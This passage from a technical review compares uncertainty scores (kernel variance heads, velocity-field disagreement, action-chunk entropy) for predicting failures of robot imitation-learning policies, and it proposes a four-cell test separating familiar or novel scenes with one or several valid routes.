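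Recognizing poorly covered tasks is still useful because nobody has a demonstration count for a new task or scene that a robot meets in deployment. It also helps in choosing what to record next. After 75 requests for demonstrations, the policy's success rate was 65.7% when the backbone head guided the requests, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% with random choice. Part of the heads' advantage could come from avoiding repeats, since the procedure allowed requests for demonstrations that the policy already had. All 75 requests guided by the backbone head returned new demonstrations, compared with 69 of those guided by disagreement and 46 of the random ones. The comparison also did not test requesting demonstrations of whichever task had the fewest, so it does not show how much the scores improve on counting demonstrations.

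### Attempts at the same task

An alarm must also distinguish between attempts at the same task that will fail and those that will succeed. Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task, which let them separate lasting differences between positions from chance differences between runs. Before the new data, differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance in outcomes, and lasting differences between positions within a task accounted for only 3% to 7%. After ten rounds, differences between tasks accounted for 27% to 37% and lasting differences between positions for 20% to 25%. The remaining variance, about 44%, came from differences between runs from the same position.

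A score can still do well at failure prediction by finding slippery cups, so they added a referral test. A stronger policy, the supervisor, takes over the starting positions with the highest scores. It has the same design as the original policy but was trained on all the demonstrations of all 40 tasks. Referral helps only where the supervisor does better. Handing over a slippery cup gains nothing if both policies drop it in 40% of runs, but handing over a wine glass gains 35 percentage points if the original policy succeeds in 60% of runs and the supervisor in 95%. A score that rises at safe choices also wastes referrals, because both policies succeed there.

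The result is the gain over random referral, divided by the gain of a ranking made with hindsight, averaged over all possible numbers of referrals, so random referral scores 0 and the hindsight ranking scores 1. The table also gives the AUROC for failure within a task. The two single-task columns use the policies after ten rounds.

| Score | Referral, all tasks together | Referral within tasks | Failure AUROC within tasks |
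|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, action head | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Kernel variance, backbone head | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Spread of actions from the same noise, across models | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.29 | 0.06 | Near or below 0.5 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 | 0.5 |

When all tasks are ranked together, the demonstration count again does at least as well as every score. Within a task, the count is constant and so has no value, and the other scores do only slightly better. Only the action head's score has a confidence interval for referral within tasks that lies above zero.

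Chance explains part of this weakness but probably not all of it. Suppose half the starting positions of a task fail in 79% of runs and the other half in 21%. Lasting differences between positions would then account for a third of the variance within the task, about the proportion that Keller and colleagues measured after ten rounds. A score that identified the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the best score. Their own comparison also suggests that chance is not the full explanation, since ranking positions by the supervisor's advantage in a single earlier run gave a referral result of 0.27 within tasks, more than twice the action head's result.

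The scores also differ on which starting positions are uncertain. The backbone head and velocity-field disagreement are both meant to measure missing knowledge, but their rank correlation within a task was only about 0.26. The outcomes are too noisy to tell which score is more accurate.

These results concern scores computed from the first image, before the robot moves. A detector that keeps scoring during the run has more information, and action-chunk entropy did well in several of Lee and Har's tests of such detectors. The results within tasks are therefore weak evidence against using entropy as a runtime alarm, though they do show that a high correlation across tasks doesn't support that use.

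### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

Because the standard starting positions differ so little, Keller and colleagues created larger differences. They trained new policies on all 379 LIBERO-10 demonstrations and changed the camera images, the instruction, the objects or the robot's state. They then measured how well each score distinguished changed starting observations from unchanged ones of the same task. Over 17 changes, the average AUROC was 0.86 for the action head, 0.81 for the backbone head and 0.80 for velocity-field disagreement.

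Some of these changes help check whether two policies share a wrong habit, such as ignoring an instruction's wording. Velocity-field disagreement distinguished strongly paraphrased instructions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.95. When the instruction came from another task and named objects absent from the scene, the AUROC was 0.97, and the action head reached 1.00. Separate heads for each camera, the instruction and the robot's state did not detect that mismatch, because each input was familiar on its own.

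The scores differ in which errors they detect. When the hand position given to the robot was off by 3 centimetres, the backbone head stayed at chance, and the action head and velocity-field disagreement each reached only 0.62. A head that used only the robot's state detected the error every time.

How well a score detects a change only partly indicates how much that change reduces success. The changes that the three scores detected best tended to reduce success the most, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Mild image noise raised the score of a wrist-camera head, with an AUROC of 0.82, but caused no observed loss of success. Dimming the light to 80% was also harmless. Among the changes that the action head detected almost perfectly, the loss ranged from less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. Some changes to the scene that it detected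 only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

The experimenters repeated the referral test with a supervisor trained on the same types of change. On unchanged scenes, both policies succeeded in 79% of runs. With a black image from the wrist camera, the original policy always failed and the supervisor succeeded in 50% of runs. With strongly paraphrased instructions, the original policy succeeded in 13% of runs and the supervisor in 58%. But when something partly hid the target object, the supervisor's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original policy's, so an alarm that correctly detected the unfamiliar image and handed over control would have lowered the success rate.

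Within tasks, the action head now had a referral result of 0.46 and a failure AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.40 and 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement. This is good evidence that both can rank attempts at the same task when the scenes differ in ways that matter. The evidence is limited to simulation and to changes the supervisor had trained for. It also doesn't cover action-chunk entropy, the score whose meaning is in dispute, even though this was the test in which missing knowledge mattered most within a task.

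### How evaluations count false alarms

None of these experiments shows whether a detector confuses a choice between valid actions with epistemic uncertainty, because that would require knowing where the choices occur. Evaluations usually count a successful run as one false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any point. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) marks when each failure begins and credits only alarms from then on. For successful runs, it still counts an alarm at any point as false, without recording what the robot was doing.

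An overall false-alarm rate can hide how often a detector flags successful runs that contain forks. Suppose one successful run in ten contains a fork, and a detector flags 80% of those runs but only 5% of the others. Its overall false-alarm rate is 12.5%. Another detector could have the same rate by flagging 12.5% of successful runs whether or not they contain a fork, but an engineer would want to treat the two detectors very differently.

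*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a detector that separates harmless novelty from failure. It first flags observations unlike the demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to discard changes that do not threaten the task. This addresses a new tablecloth but not a choice of route, because a familiar scene with several possible routes is not an anomaly.

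No study appears to have labelled decision points in robot runs and counted the false alarms at those points, though a few come close. Ben-Ami and colleagues compared entropy with their own score on the task with two moka pots, but they used the scores to time replanning, not to raise alarms. Römer and colleagues used an artificial problem in which every input had two valid groups of outputs, so they had no case with a single answer for comparison. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* compares three cases, one certain, one with two valid actions and one unfamiliar, but only in an artificial problem.

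### A test with four cells

A direct test would include both familiar and novel scenes, each with either one valid action or several, and count alarms separately in each of the four conditions. The experimenters would assign scenes to conditions by how they built them, not by any score. The table uses the box and the vase as examples.

| Scene | Valid routes | Example | Missing knowledge? | Should a failure alarm go off? |
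|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | One | Box with a wall on its right | No | No |
| Familiar | Two | Box with both sides open | No | No |
| Novel | One | Vase with a handle on the left | Yes | Yes, if the robot heads left |
| Novel | Two | Vase without a handle | Yes | Only if the robot still fails |

Comparing the two familiar cells shows how much a choice between safe routes raises the alarm rate. Comparing each novel cell with the familiar one above it with the same number of routes shows the effect of missing knowledge. Comparing the two novel cells shows whether the alarm responds to unfamiliarity or danger. If the networks ignore the handle, the numbers from the earlier example give entropies of about 0.10, 0.69, 0.20 and 0.20 from the top row to the bottom, and mutual information of 0, 0, 0.49 and 0.49. By this test, mutual information measures missing knowledge and entropy does not,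 but neither can distinguish the dangerous vase from the harmless one. Experimenters would therefore have to record the outcome of every run as well as the alarm.

Labeling the options for the cells is easy because, as Römer and colleagues observe, choices in demonstrations are usually discrete, such as which object to pick up first or whether to grasp it from the side or from above. The scenes need more care, because they must not reveal which option a demonstrator took. Yang found that measures of variety in a dataset did not predict where the choice of action-generating component would matter, and were wrong on all six datasets tested from one standard collection. Yang concludes that benchmarks need tasks where the state does not indicate which option to take.

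The familiar cells also need comparable coverage, or the test would repeat the problem that the demonstration count revealed. Even equal totals may not be enough. If 50 demonstrators pass each version of the box, all 50 show the only route past the walled box, but only about 25 show each route past the open one. A policy could then have too little practice on both open-box routes. Comparing policies trained on 50 and 100 open-box demonstrations would show whether the extra data lowers the alarm rate, as it should if the alarm reflects missing knowledge.

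The policy must have kept both routes. Zhang and colleagues found that most of their Push-T policies had settled on one direction, and with such a policy the second cell would be another version of the first. Experimenters can check whether a policy kept both routes by repeatedly restoring the same state before the fork in a simulator and counting the routes the policy takes.

Researchers would then count alarms only in a short period around the decision point and compare that count with the count from an equally long period on the walled side. Keller and colleagues used a similar pairing when they changed a scene during a run, comparing the 50 steps after the change with the same steps of an unchanged run that had the same starting position and random seed. Researchers would also need to set the alarm threshold twice, once using successful runs without forks and once using a mixture of runs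 with and without forks, because forks in the calibration runs can raise the threshold.

This requires a moderate number of runs. If the true alarm rates were 5% at the walled box and 20% at the open one, the difference would be more than three standard errors with 100 runs in each cell. With 20 runs in each, the size of several published real-robot tests, the difference would be about one and a half standard errors.

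Testing action-token entropy requires a policy that outputs action tokens, such as OpenVLA or π0-FAST. Keller and colleagues measured training-data coverage, but on a policy without action tokens. The main studies of token entropy used policies with action tokens, but compared the scores with failures, movement quality or an expert's judgement that the robot needed help, not with training-data coverage.
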